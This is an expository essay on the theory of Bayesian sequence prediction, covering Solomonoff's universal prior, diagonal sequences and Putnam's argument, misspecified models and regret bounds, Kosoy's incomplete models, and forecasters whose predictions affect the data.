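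Like any prior, M gives positive probability to at most countably many long-run shares of ones. For all but countably many biases, the coin is therefore singular with respect to M, and strong merging fails. M does give positive probability to the incomputable share r, which is a counterexample to the stronger claim in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that M gives every incomputable share probability zero. Let aₙ be the estimate of r from running the first n programs for n steps each and recording which have halted. These estimates converge to r, although no algorithm can determine how close they are. A coin with bias aₙ on toss n is a computable process, and its share of ones tends to r with probability one. M gives this process positive weight, so it also gives the share r positive probability.

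Short-range forecasts hardly suffer. Under the uniform prior, the forecast (s + 1)/(n + 2) depends only on the number of tosses n and the number of ones s, so we can compute it whatever the bias is. For a coin of bias p, the expected total extra log loss after n tosses is about

½ ln n − ½ ln(2πe · p(1 − p)).

For an incomputable bias near 0.65, this is 2.8 after a thousand tosses, 6.2 after a million and 9.7 after a billion. It grows like ½ ln n because n tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so only about its first ½ log₂ n binary digits matter. After a million tosses, that is ten digits, and learning each one adds about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total. A short program can contain these ten digits even though no algorithm can produce all the digits of r.

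M does nearly as well as the uniform prior. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) derives this from dominance. The uniform prior ξ is itself a computable measure, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ξ)) · ξ(x) for every history x. If KLₙ is the KL divergence over the first n observations, then for every true process μ, computable or not,

KLₙ(μ, M) ≤ KLₙ(μ, ξ) + K(ξ) ln 2.

If K(ξ) is 100 bits, the last term is 69.3, and M's expected extra loss over a million tosses is at most about 76, or 0.00008 per toss. The inequality for M(x) implies that M's coefficients shrink no faster than a constant times 1/(n + 1), so M merges almost weakly with every coin of fixed bias. The inequality does not imply that M merges weakly, because adding hypotheses to a prior can make the forecasts inaccurate at rare steps.

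The upper bound on M's total expected loss does not depend on n if the bias is computable, but grows like ½ ln n if it is not. For most families of processes with d real-valued parameters, the bound grows like (d/2) ln n. For example, it is about ln n for a first-order Markov process with two incomputable probabilities.

### The diagonal sequence

For every predictor, there is a sequence that always takes the bit the predictor thinks less likely. We can construct it for Laplace's rule, taking a one whenever the two bits are equally likely:

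| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a one | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Actual bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability given to the actual bit | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

The sequence alternates forever, yet the forecaster never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above one half. After 100 steps its total log loss is 71.4, compared with zero for a forecaster that knows the pattern.

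We could add the alternating sequence to the prior with weight ½. The new forecaster assigns probability ¾ to a one on the first step, so the new diagonal sequence, 01101010…, begins with a zero, which refutes the added hypothesis. Adding this new sequence to the prior as well would produce another diagonal sequence.

If the predictor is computable, so is its diagonal sequence, on which it guesses wrong at every step, as in Putnam's argument against Carnap. The program that generates this sequence needs to contain little more than the predictor itself. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of the program takes 100, M makes at most 1,100 wrong guesses on the sequence.

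M has a diagonal sequence too, but no ordinary program can produce it, since M's forecasts converge on every computable sequence. A program could produce it with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. To find out whether M(x) exceeds some fraction q, we write a program that keeps improving its lower bound on M(x) and halts once the bound exceeds q, then ask the oracle whether that program halts. Repeating this for different values of q gives M(x), and therefore the forecasts, to any accuracy. If we calculate each forecast to within 0.01 and use the bit that looks less likely as the next bit of the sequence, M never gives the actual bit a probability above 0.51.

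Suppose we also make the calculation more accurate at each step, so that the errors have a finite sum. Then M(hₙ) stays below a constant times 2⁻ⁿ, and by Levin's criterion the sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. This means it passes every effective test for coin tosses, even though it is deterministic. Someone with the oracle could predict it perfectly, but M keeps losing about 0.69 per step.

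### Telling mild cases from severe ones

M can make few wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence even when the sequence is incomputable. Suppose the data are the binary digits of r, which record whether each program halts. If we know how many of the first n programs halt, we can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and we then know that the rest never will. So n and this count are enough to describe the first n digits. When n is one million, this description takes fewer than 60 bits, plus a constant that does not depend on n. As with computable sequences, the length of the description limits the number of wrong guesses M makes, here over the first million digits.

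A halting oracle is enough to construct M's diagonal sequence, but the first n bits depend on the oracle's answers for exponentially many programs. If they depended only on the answers for the first N programs, a description of length proportional to log N would determine them. The diagonal sequence is random, so its first n bits have no description much shorter than n bits, and N must therefore grow exponentially with n.

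*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states in summary that success depends on how fast the ratio of the prior's probability to the true probability goes to zero. The next table applies this to M. The first row is for a coin whose bias on toss n is 0.5 + 0.4/n if the nth program halts and 0.5 − 0.4/n otherwise. Each constant depends on the universal machine, not on the number of steps.

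| True process | M's expected extra log loss over a million steps | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Coin of bias 0.5 ± 0.4/n, with incomputable signs | at most 0.6 plus a constant | strong merging |
| Coin of incomputable fixed bias near 0.65 | at most 6.2 plus a constant | almost weak merging |
| The digits of r | at most 40 plus a constant | almost weak merging |
| Zeros, except that every tenth bit is the one M thinks less likely | about 69,000 | large errors on a tenth of all steps |
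| M's diagonal sequence | about 693,000 | large errors on every step |

The first process is incomputable because computing its probabilities would solve the halting problem. But the sum of its squared Hellinger distances from a fair coin is about 0.317, the same as for the fast-drifting coin. The process is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the fair coin, and so with respect to M.

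We can often recognize a mild case without analysing M directly. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, M's average extra loss vanishes if some computable predictor's total expected divergence from the truth grows more slowly than n. For the coin with incomputable bias, predicting with a uniform prior over the bias meets this condition. We don't need to know which predictor works, because M gives positive weight to every computable predictor.

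### What Putnam's argument shows about Solomonoff's proposal

Putnam's target was Carnap's attempt to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions that Putnam thought any such definition should meet:

1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability of its next instance must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there.
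2. An algorithm must be able to find, at any stage, how much longer a pattern has to continue before its next instance gets a probability above 0.5.

No prior can meet both conditions. If one did, the construction used earlier to show that no algorithm can approximate M's forecasts from below would produce a computable sequence that violates the first condition.

Putnam's example of a computable pattern was a law that objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must also be able to establish it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take this law seriously, and that a system of inductive logic need not learn every computable pattern. He proposed considering only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, as in a Markov process.

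Solomonoff's M satisfies the first condition but not the second. It learns every computable pattern, which is consistent with Putnam's argument because M is not computable.

Putnam also believed that other methods could meet both conditions. His example was a scientist who always goes down a list of hypotheses and accepts the first one that agrees with the data so far. If someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist will come to accept it and never give it up. But no algorithm can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, concludes that the scientist either uses an incomputable list or misses some patterns. A Bayesian who chooses a countable set of hypotheses faces the same choice, so Putnam's argument is no reason to prefer another method to Bayesian updating.

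One could defend M more modestly by claiming that it predicts about as well as any possible predictor, rather than that it learns every possible truth. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds if any method does. This defense requires a class of possible predictors that includes M and in which none predicts much better than M. The semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below seem to form such a class, since M dominates them all.

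Sterkenburg objects that a predictor is a rule for making forecasts, and M's forecasts are harder to approximate than its probabilities for histories. The forecasts are only limit-computable: an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but it cannot bound their error at any stage. If this is enough for M to count as a possible predictor, then all other limit-computable predictors must count too, including one that predicts M's diagonal sequence perfectly.

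People can't use M by working with its approximations either. A user has to decide at each step when to stop improving the estimate and make a forecast. Sterkenburg points out in the later paper on Solomonoff induction that if an algorithm makes these decisions, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer universal. If no algorithm can make them, the user does not have a usable method. Putnam's conclusion that there is no universal learning machine therefore still holds, even though M learns every computable process.

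### Larger classes of hypotheses

If the true process is missing from the prior, the obvious repair is to add more hypotheses. Hutter's 2005 survey of computability classes examines how far this can go. It compares measures and semimeasures that an algorithm can compute to any accuracy, approximate from below, or only compute in the limit. For each pair of classes, it determines whether some member of the first dominates every member of the second. The main results are:

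| Hypotheses that the prior should dominate | Is there a computable prior? | One that an algorithm can approximate from below? | A limit-computable one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computable measures | no | yes | yes |
| All semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below | no | yes | yes |
| All limit-computable measures | no | no | no |

Every "yes" is due to M, which belongs to the class it dominates. The first column follows from the diagonal argument for computable priors. The last row follows from the same argument with a halting oracle, because a function is limit-computable exactly when an algorithm with a halting oracle can compute it to any accuracy.

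For one direction of this equivalence, suppose an algorithm uses the oracle. We can replace the oracle by guessing that each program runs forever unless we have already seen it halt. A calculation to a given accuracy needs only finitely many answers, so eventually all the guesses it uses are right and the result stops changing. For the other direction, we can use the oracle to check whether any later estimate will differ from the current one by more than a given amount, so we know when to stop.

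Every limit-computable prior therefore has a limit-computable diagonal sequence. A mixture of all limit-computable measures still exists, since there are only countably many. It merges strongly with the coin of bias r and predicts M's diagonal sequence with finitely many wrong guesses. But the mixture is not limit-computable, so no algorithm can compute its forecasts, even in the limit. It also has its own diagonal sequence, which a machine with a stronger oracle could compute. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how powerful an oracle they require.

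No class of processes is the largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate. Given any such prior, we can mix it in equal parts with the hypothesis that the true sequence is the prior's diagonal sequence. The mixture is still limit-computable, and it dominates everything the old prior did as well as the process that produces the diagonal sequence. Hutter mentions a natural class, discovered by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that is larger than M's and also has a member that dominates all the others. The diagonal argument applies to that member too.

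### Is the physical world computable?

A defender of Solomonoff's prior can reply that the processes it leaves out never occur in nature. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of computability reasonable. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* adds that an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. The original thesis, however, concerns what people or machines can calculate by following explicit rules. The claim that nature is computable is a separate, physical thesis. Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who doubted that nature is "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

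The physical thesis can allow for randomness. Solomonoff's guarantee requires computable probabilities but not computable outcomes. For example, tosses of a fair coin produce an incomputable sequence with probability one, but the measure is computable, so M merges with it.

On the other hand, computable laws of nature would not be enough for this reply, which also needs an assumption about initial conditions. Suppose the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. At each step we observe whether the number is at least one half, and then the system doubles it and drops the integer part. This law is simple and deterministic, but the observations are the binary digits of the initial state. If those digits form M's diagonal sequence, M fails at every step, but if the initial state comes from a uniform distribution, the observations are fair coin tosses and M merges with the process.

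A weaker reply is that the world is at least approximately computable. This helps only if the approximation remains good as the data accumulate. A computable model that closely matches the true probabilities for the first N observations is not enough, because every process has such a model for every N, in the form of a finite table of sufficiently accurate probabilities.

Suppose a computable model's forecasts are always off by 0.01 when the true probability is one half. The expected extra log loss is about 0.0002 per step, or 200 over a million steps. M's average extra loss is then at most 0.0002 plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. By Pinsker's inequality, M's typical error in the long run is at most about 0.01. This bound may be good enough in practice, but it does not guarantee that M's forecasts converge.

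M's expected average loss vanishes if there are computable models with arbitrarily small average divergence from the truth. The model can differ for each level of accuracy, since M gives positive weight to each one. The coin with bias r meets this condition, because rational biases come arbitrarily close to r. Strong merging follows if the total expected divergence from a single computable measure stays finite over the infinite sequence. The coin with incomputable signs meets this stricter condition, but a model with a constant error of 0.01 does not.

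Even if the world is exactly computable, the reply works only for M. Any predictor that people can run has a computable diagonal sequence, which a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own can generate. Someone who uses a computable approximation to M therefore needs another reason to think this sequence will not occur, especially if the world contains a copy of the predictor.

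## What can be guaranteed when no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other. The weights add up to one even if every hypothesis is false, so the data can make a forecaster almost certain of a false one. But a mixture is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis in it, whether or not any of them is true.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster gives weight ½ each to two coins that land 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4, and the true coin is fair. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin by 3, and each 0 divides them by 3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s.

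| Lead | Weight on the 3/4 coin | Forecast of a one |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.012 | 0.256 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.744 |

The lead is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability. After 10,000 tosses its typical size is about 100, which corresponds to odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one. With probability about 0.98, one of the coins then has more than 98% of the weight. But with probability one, the walk crosses zero infinitely often, so the forecaster never settles on either coin, and the forecasts swing between about 1/4 and 3/4 forever. The share of tosses on which they are near 1/2 tends to zero, so even almost weak merging fails.

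The forecast for the first toss was exactly right. The mistake was to assume that one of the two biases governs every toss, which already gives the history 11 a probability of 5/16 instead of 1/4. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes the same behaviour for an equal mixture of two normal distributions, where the forecaster starts with the right probabilities and updating makes them wrong.

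Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the weight ends up on a set that may contain more than one hypothesis, and that it need not converge to any fixed division among them. For two equally good hypotheses, *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the weight on one of them comes to resemble a fair coin toss, close to 0 or close to 1 with equal chances, rather than settling near ½.

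Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near ties behave the same way for a long time. If the true bias is 0.505, the 3/4 coin is slightly better, yet after 10,000 tosses the 1/4 coin is still ahead with probability about 0.16.

### When one hypothesis is closest

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the forecaster has finitely many hypotheses of the same kind, the weight goes to the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. To see why, take two hypotheses a and b. Each observation adds a term to the logarithm of the odds of a against b, and the expected value of that term is

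KL(μ, b) − KL(μ, a), for a single observation.

The average term tends to this value by the law of large numbers. If a is closer to the truth, the odds in favour of a therefore grow exponentially.

For a true bias of 0.6, the divergence is 0.054 from the 3/4 coin and 0.274 from the 1/4 coin. The odds in favor of the 3/4 coin grow roughly like e^(0.22n) after n tosses, so the forecaster becomes certain of that coin and its forecasts approach 0.75, which is off by 0.15. The forecaster also takes longer to settle on the 3/4 coin than it would if the true bias were 3/4. After 50 tosses, the probability that the 3/4 coin is not yet ahead is about 0.1, compared with about 0.0001 if the true bias were 3/4.

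*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) gives a form of Berk's result that also covers infinitely many hypotheses. Under some regularity conditions, the weight concentrates on the set of closest hypotheses. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Peter Grünwald and John Langford found a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional set of hypotheses in which most of the weight stays on bad hypotheses forever, though it keeps shifting among them.

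Near-certainty is therefore no evidence that a hypothesis is true. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* gives another example, in which the forecaster assumes a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but the data have variance 2. The forecaster becomes certain that the mean is 0 and remains certain that the variance is 1, even as the variance of the observed data tends to 2. A competent statistician would notice the mismatch, but Bayes' rule has no step that checks for it.

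### A guarantee for every sequence

We can compare the forecaster with a rival without assuming a true process. The forecaster's regret is its total log loss on the actual data minus the rival's. In this section we use base-2 logarithms, so a forecast of ½ adds one bit of loss.

Let ν be any semimeasure in Solomonoff's mixture M. Since ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)),

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every finite history x.

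Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

The left-hand side is M's total log loss on x, and the first term on the right is the rival's. M's regret is therefore at most K(ν) bits on every sequence, after any number of observations. If the rival has a 500-bit description, the regret over a million observations is at most 500 bits, an average of 0.0005 bits per observation. For other mixtures the bound is −log₂ w, where w is the rival's weight.

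μ does not appear in the derivation, so the data can come from an incomputable process or from an adversary. The rivals include every computable forecasting method, because the forecasts of any such method determine a computable measure. *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a post on LessWrong, applies this to people, arguing that if a person's reasoning is computable, their total score can exceed Solomonoff's by at most a constant, even in an uncomputable universe that favours them. On this view, using M does not require assuming that the world is computable, because M only has to do as well as anyone whose reasoning is computable.

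The earlier guarantee for computable processes is a special case. If the true process μ is one of the rivals, setting ν = μ and taking expected values gives the bound on total expected KL divergence.

### Small regret and large errors

A forecaster can have small regret without ever approaching the truth. In the two-coin example, each coin has weight ½, so the forecaster's total loss never exceeds the better coin's by more than one bit. But predicting with a fair coin, which is not among the hypotheses, would have reduced the loss by about 0.21 bits per toss, or about 207,000 bits over a million tosses.

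M's diagonal sequence, which always takes the bit that M thinks less likely, is a more extreme case. If we calculate M's forecasts ever more accurately as we construct it, M(hₙ) stays below c · 2⁻ⁿ for some constant c. Combining this with the dominance inequality, we get

2^(−K(ν)) · ν(hₙ) ≤ M(hₙ) ≤ c · 2⁻ⁿ,

and therefore

−log₂ ν(hₙ) ≥ n − K(ν) − log₂ c.

A fair coin loses exactly n bits on the first n symbols of this sequence, and no computable predictor ν beats the coin by more than K(ν) + log₂ c bits, however large n is. If the nth calculation is accurate to within 2^(−n−3), c is below 1.3, so a predictor with a 100-bit description beats the coin by fewer than 101 bits. M's guarantee therefore holds on this sequence only because every computable predictor also does badly.

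### Competing with an uncountable set

The bound −log₂ w is useful only for rivals with positive weight, and a mixture can give positive weight to only countably many. Regret can still be small against some uncountable sets, such as the coins of fixed bias. By the earlier calculation, the uniform prior over biases gives every history of n observations at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any such coin gives it. Its regret is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits after a million observations, even if no coin produced the data. On the alternating sequence 010101…, for example, the uniform prior does nearly as well as the fair coin, which is the best coin for that sequence, but neither predicts the alternation.

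*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (Ryabko, 2010) separates three goals for a forecaster given a general set of processes: to predict every process in the set, to predict every process that some member of the set predicts, or to do as well as the best member whatever process generates the data. For strong merging, any forecaster that achieves one of these goals achieves all three. If ξ merges with every member, then every process that a member merges with is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, so ξ merges with it too. If a member does not merge with the true process, its distance from that process tends to 1 with positive probability, the worst possible loss by Ryabko's measure.

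Under average KL divergence, a forecaster can predict every process in a set without matching the set's best member on all data. Suppose the set contains one process for each infinite sequence. The process gives the next bit of its sequence probability 2/3 as long as the data follow the sequence, and is a fair coin afterwards. A fair coin predicts all these processes on average, because data from each process soon leave its sequence. But on any given sequence, the corresponding process loses only log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits per step, while every forecaster loses at least one bit per step on a sequence built by always choosing a next bit to which it gives probability at most 1/2. No forecaster can therefore match the best member on all data.

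If we replace 2/3 with n/(n + 1) at step n, the process loses only about 20 bits on its sequence over the first million steps. Every sequence then has a member that predicts it, so even the intermediate goal cannot be achieved.

| Set of processes | Predict every member | Predict whatever some member predicts | Match the best member on any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any countable set | yes | yes | yes |
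| All Markov processes | yes | yes | yes |
| One process per sequence, with probability 2/3 | yes | yes | no |
| One process per sequence, with probability n/(n + 1) | yes | no | no |
| All stationary processes | yes | no | no |

For Markov processes, a mixture of those with rational probabilities is enough. The middle entry for stationary processes comes from Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible*.

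### Where every mixture fails

When the data can come from anywhere, some forecaster may be able to match the best member of a set even though no mixture of the members can. Ryabko conjectured this, and *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) confirms it with a counterexample. For the intermediate goal, Ryabko had proved that a mixture succeeds whenever any forecaster does.

Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2. Consider all sequences of zeros and ones in which the share of ones tends to 1/3 at a certain rate, and define one hypothesis for each sequence. As long as the data follow the sequence, its hypothesis predicts 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. After the data first depart from the sequence, it predicts 2 with probability 1 at every step.

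Suppose one of these sequences is the true one. Its own hypothesis loses about 0.918 bits per step. A forecaster who doesn't know the sequence can match this loss by using a coin of bias 1/3. To cover all other data, Ryabko mixes the coin with a uniform forecast over the three symbols and with hypotheses that predict only 2s from some point on.

A Bayesian whose hypotheses all come from the set does much worse. After a history hₙ, only hypotheses whose sequences begin with hₙ remain, so

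ξ(hₙ) = β(hₙ) · W(hₙ),

where β(hₙ) is the coin's probability for the history and W(hₙ) is the total prior weight of the remaining hypotheses. The factor β(hₙ) already costs 0.918 bits per step. About 2^(0.918n) histories of length n have the right share of ones, and the prior has to divide its weight among them, which costs at least another 0.918 bits per step on average. Over 1,000 steps, the coin loses about 918 bits and the mixture about 1,837. Uniform guessing among the three symbols would lose only 1,585.

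Each hypothesis already assigns its own sequence so little probability that a small prior weight reduces it further than is acceptable. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the hypotheses have the same problem, so a forecaster has to look outside the set.

The counterexample is artificial, because each hypothesis predicts 2s forever after one unexpected bit. Ryabko notes that we can make the hypotheses less extreme by averaging each with a uniform forecast, and the mixture still falls short by a fixed amount per step. But any set of hypotheses that produces this failure must be uncountable, so the result doesn't apply to M or to anyone with a countable list of hypotheses.

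This cannot happen when the true process belongs to the set, because some countable mixture of members does nearly as well as any other forecaster, as we saw earlier. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, therefore recommends choosing a set large enough to contain the true process, even if this means a permanent average loss. One example is a set of processes that can change abruptly at unknown times. This advice helps only if we know enough about the process to be confident that some manageable set contains it.

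### Closeness to the truth or to the best rival

The main argument for comparing forecasts with the best rival is that it requires no assumption about where the data come from. Comparing them with the truth usually requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considers this unrealistic because a forecaster is always more complex than each of its hypotheses, so the environment would have to be simpler than the forecaster. We can also calculate regret from the forecasts and the data, whereas we can't observe the true probabilities.

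Kosoy points out, however, that regret guarantees usually cover only short-range forecasts. A Bayesian who has merged strongly with the true process can also rely on forecasts about the arbitrarily distant future. And as the example of the two coins shows, a forecaster can match its best rival and still forecast badly if all the rivals are bad.

A Bayesian with small regret in log loss may still have large squared error. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports an experiment in which a Bayesian averages over regression models with up to 50 variables, of which only four matter. The models assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, but about half of the data points have no noise. Until about the hundredth observation, the squared error of the Bayesian's predictions was about three times that of the best hypothesis, even though the Bayesian's total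 log loss was lower.

For any single hypothesis in this experiment, a log loss close to the best implies a squared error close to the best. This implication doesn't hold for the Bayesian's forecast, which averages many hypotheses and can differ greatly from each of them. The paper proposes learning more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power below one, chosen from the data. In its experiments, this method performed far better than standard updating when the model was wrong, and nearly as well when it was right.

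One compromise, Ryabko's intermediate goal, is to assume that some hypothesis predicts the data well without being true. Kosoy proposes another, in which a hypothesis has to be true but describes only part of the data.

### Hypotheses about part of the data

Suppose the observations are pairs of bits, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. The first bits can follow any process, perhaps one too complex for any forecaster to learn. We would still like a forecaster to learn that the second bit copies the first.

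A bound on regret does not ensure good forecasts of the predictable bits in a sequence. Suppose the sequence consists of pairs, each a bit followed by its copy, and a rival forecasts ½ for every first bit and is certain of every copy. The rival's log loss is then one bit per pair. If the first bits happen to be easy to predict, a forecaster could lose almost nothing on them, lose nearly one bit per pair on bad forecasts of the copies, and still have small regret.

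Kosoy represents a partial hypothesis, called an incomplete model, as a convex set of probability measures, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with a single member. The set for the copying rule contains every measure under which the second bit of each pair is certain to equal the first. Another of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor with three possible readings, each with probability at least 0.1 at every step.

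The theorem, for observations with finitely many possible values, is:

*For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster such that, whenever the true process belongs to a model on the list, the distance between the forecast and that model, updated on the data so far, goes to zero with probability one.*

The forecast converges to the set, not to the true process. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the next pair will match tends to one, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the first bit of each pair. If the true process satisfies several models on the list, the forecast converges to all of them. An adversary may choose the true process from the set, and may base that choice on the forecasts.

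The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Suppose a bit is certain to copy an earlier one, but the forecaster gives this probability 0.9. A gambler can pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bits match, and make a certain profit of $0.10. For every incomplete model, Kosoy constructs gamblers who expect to profit whenever the forecast is too far from the model, whichever of its members is the true process. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the forecaster can always set prices at which all the gamblers together make no net profit. Each gambler's total profit then stays bounded, so the forecast cannot stay away from a model that contains the truth. Vovk's Sceptic bets in a similar way, but here the forecaster sets the prices to prevent unlimited winnings.

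The theorem measures distance with a version of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is weaker than total variation distance. It compares the expected values that two measures give to payoffs that change little between nearby sequences. In the copying example, two continuations of the data are at distance 1 if they differ on the next observation, ½ if they first differ on the one after that, then ¼, and so on, so a payoff can depend only slightly on the distant future. Kosoy restarts this scale at every step because otherwise all continuations of a long history would count as nearly identical and convergence would be trivial.

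If two forecasts are at distance d in this metric, their probabilities for any event that the next k observations settle differ by at most (1 + 2^(k−1)) · d, which is 513d for ten observations. Convergence therefore makes forecasts accurate over any fixed horizon, and for an ordinary hypothesis it amounts to weak merging. The forecaster becomes confident that the next thousand pairs will match, but may never become confident that all future pairs will. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider how much computation the forecaster would need.

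### From partial forecasts to decisions

A partial hypothesis does not give each action a single expected payoff. In infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that develops Kosoy's approach, a decision-maker instead judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over the measures in the set. In the copying example, suppose the decision-maker can bet $1 at even odds on each bit. Betting that the second bit will match the first wins $1 under every measure in the set. Betting on the first bit could lose $1, so the decision-maker declines that bet.

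*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this rule to agents that learn from rewards. It relates the approach to credal sets, the closed convex sets of probabilities that the philosopher Isaac Levi used to represent beliefs. The infra-Bayesian version is more general because it attaches an offset to each measure, a constant used to calculate the expected payoff.

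Other work studies how a decision-maker can learn which set is correct. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), co-authored by Kosoy, seeks bounds on the payoff lost during this learning. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers repeated choices between options whose payoffs are uncertain in this way. It measures regret against the payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, and notes that this is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. A bettor who learns the copying rule and wins $1 per pair has no regret by this standard, even if every pair's first bit turns out to be zero and a luckier bettor could have won $2 per pair.

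## When the predictor is part of what it predicts

So far, the true process has not depended on the forecaster. But forecasters are part of the world they forecast, which creates two problems. First, describing a world that contains the predictor may take more computing power than any of the predictor's hypotheses has. Second, forecasts can change the data, as when a published forecast of a bank run leads people to withdraw their money. Each problem can occur without the other. If a computer runs the predictor in a locked room and nobody reads the output, only the first problem arises. A forecaster who uses only past averages can still cause the second, without the first, if the forecasts move a market.

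### Hypotheses with too little computing power

Solomonoff's M cannot be computed, so a world that runs M is not computable either, and none of M's hypotheses fully describes it. Giving the hypotheses a halting oracle does not help, because, as *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out, a halting oracle answers questions only about machines that have no halting oracle themselves. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that the same problem remains for every deterministic oracle.

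Predictors that we can run have a similar problem with time. Suppose a predictor runs every program of up to 20 bits for a million steps before each forecast. There are about two million such programs, so each forecast takes about 2 × 10¹² steps. A world that runs this predictor needs at least that many steps for each observation, but the predictor runs each program for only a million. Shortcuts cannot in general bring the world within this limit, because if one of the allowed programs could produce the predictor's diagonal sequence, the predictor would give that program positive weight and learn the sequence, which is impossible.

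The mismatch worsens predictions only if the predictor's computations affect the data. If the computer in the locked room has no effect on coin tosses outside, M predicts the tosses as well as it would without the mismatch.

### Forecasts that change the data

Suppose the probability of a one depends on the forecast q that the forecaster has just announced, through a response rule r. If the forecaster's prior is ξ, the true probability of a one after the history h is

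μ(1 | h) = r(q), where q = ξ(1 | h).

Once we fix ξ, this formula gives every next-step probability, so it determines exactly one measure μ. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem allows μ to depend on ξ. If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, the forecaster merges strongly with μ. This guarantee covers the data that these forecasts bring about, but not the data that would have followed different forecasts.

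When the process does not depend on the forecaster, we can satisfy absolute continuity by adding the process to the prior with positive weight. We lose this usual method when the process depends on the forecasts, because changing the prior changes the forecasts, and so changes the process.

Whether any prior succeeds depends on the response rule. Suppose the chance of a one is 0.9 − 0.5q, where q is the forecast probability of a one. If the forecaster is certain that the coin is fair, the true bias is 0.65. If the forecaster switches to 0.65, the true bias becomes 0.575, and switching to 0.575 makes it 0.6125. Each switch halves the forecast's distance from 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is correct because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so a forecaster who is certain that the bias is 0.6 has exactly the right prior.

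A forecaster with a uniform prior over biases converges to 0.6 without knowing the rule. When the share of ones is above 0.6, the chance of another one falls below 0.6, which pulls the share back down. After n observations, the forecast typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.35/√n and from the true probability by about 0.52/√n. These errors go to zero, so the forecaster merges weakly with the process. But the sum of their squares grows like ln n, so strong merging fails, as it does for a coin of fixed bias.

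Every continuous response rule has at least one correct forecast. The difference r(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1, so it must be zero somewhere. There may be several. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.1 for forecasts up to 0.3, rises in a straight line to 0.9 as the forecast rises to 0.7, and then stays there. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are then all correct.

Now suppose the chance of a one is 0.9 if q is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Then the forecast always differs from the true chance by at least 0.4. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore at least 0.16 at every step, and its sum over all steps is infinite. So μ and ξ are singular whatever prior we choose, and even almost weak merging fails.

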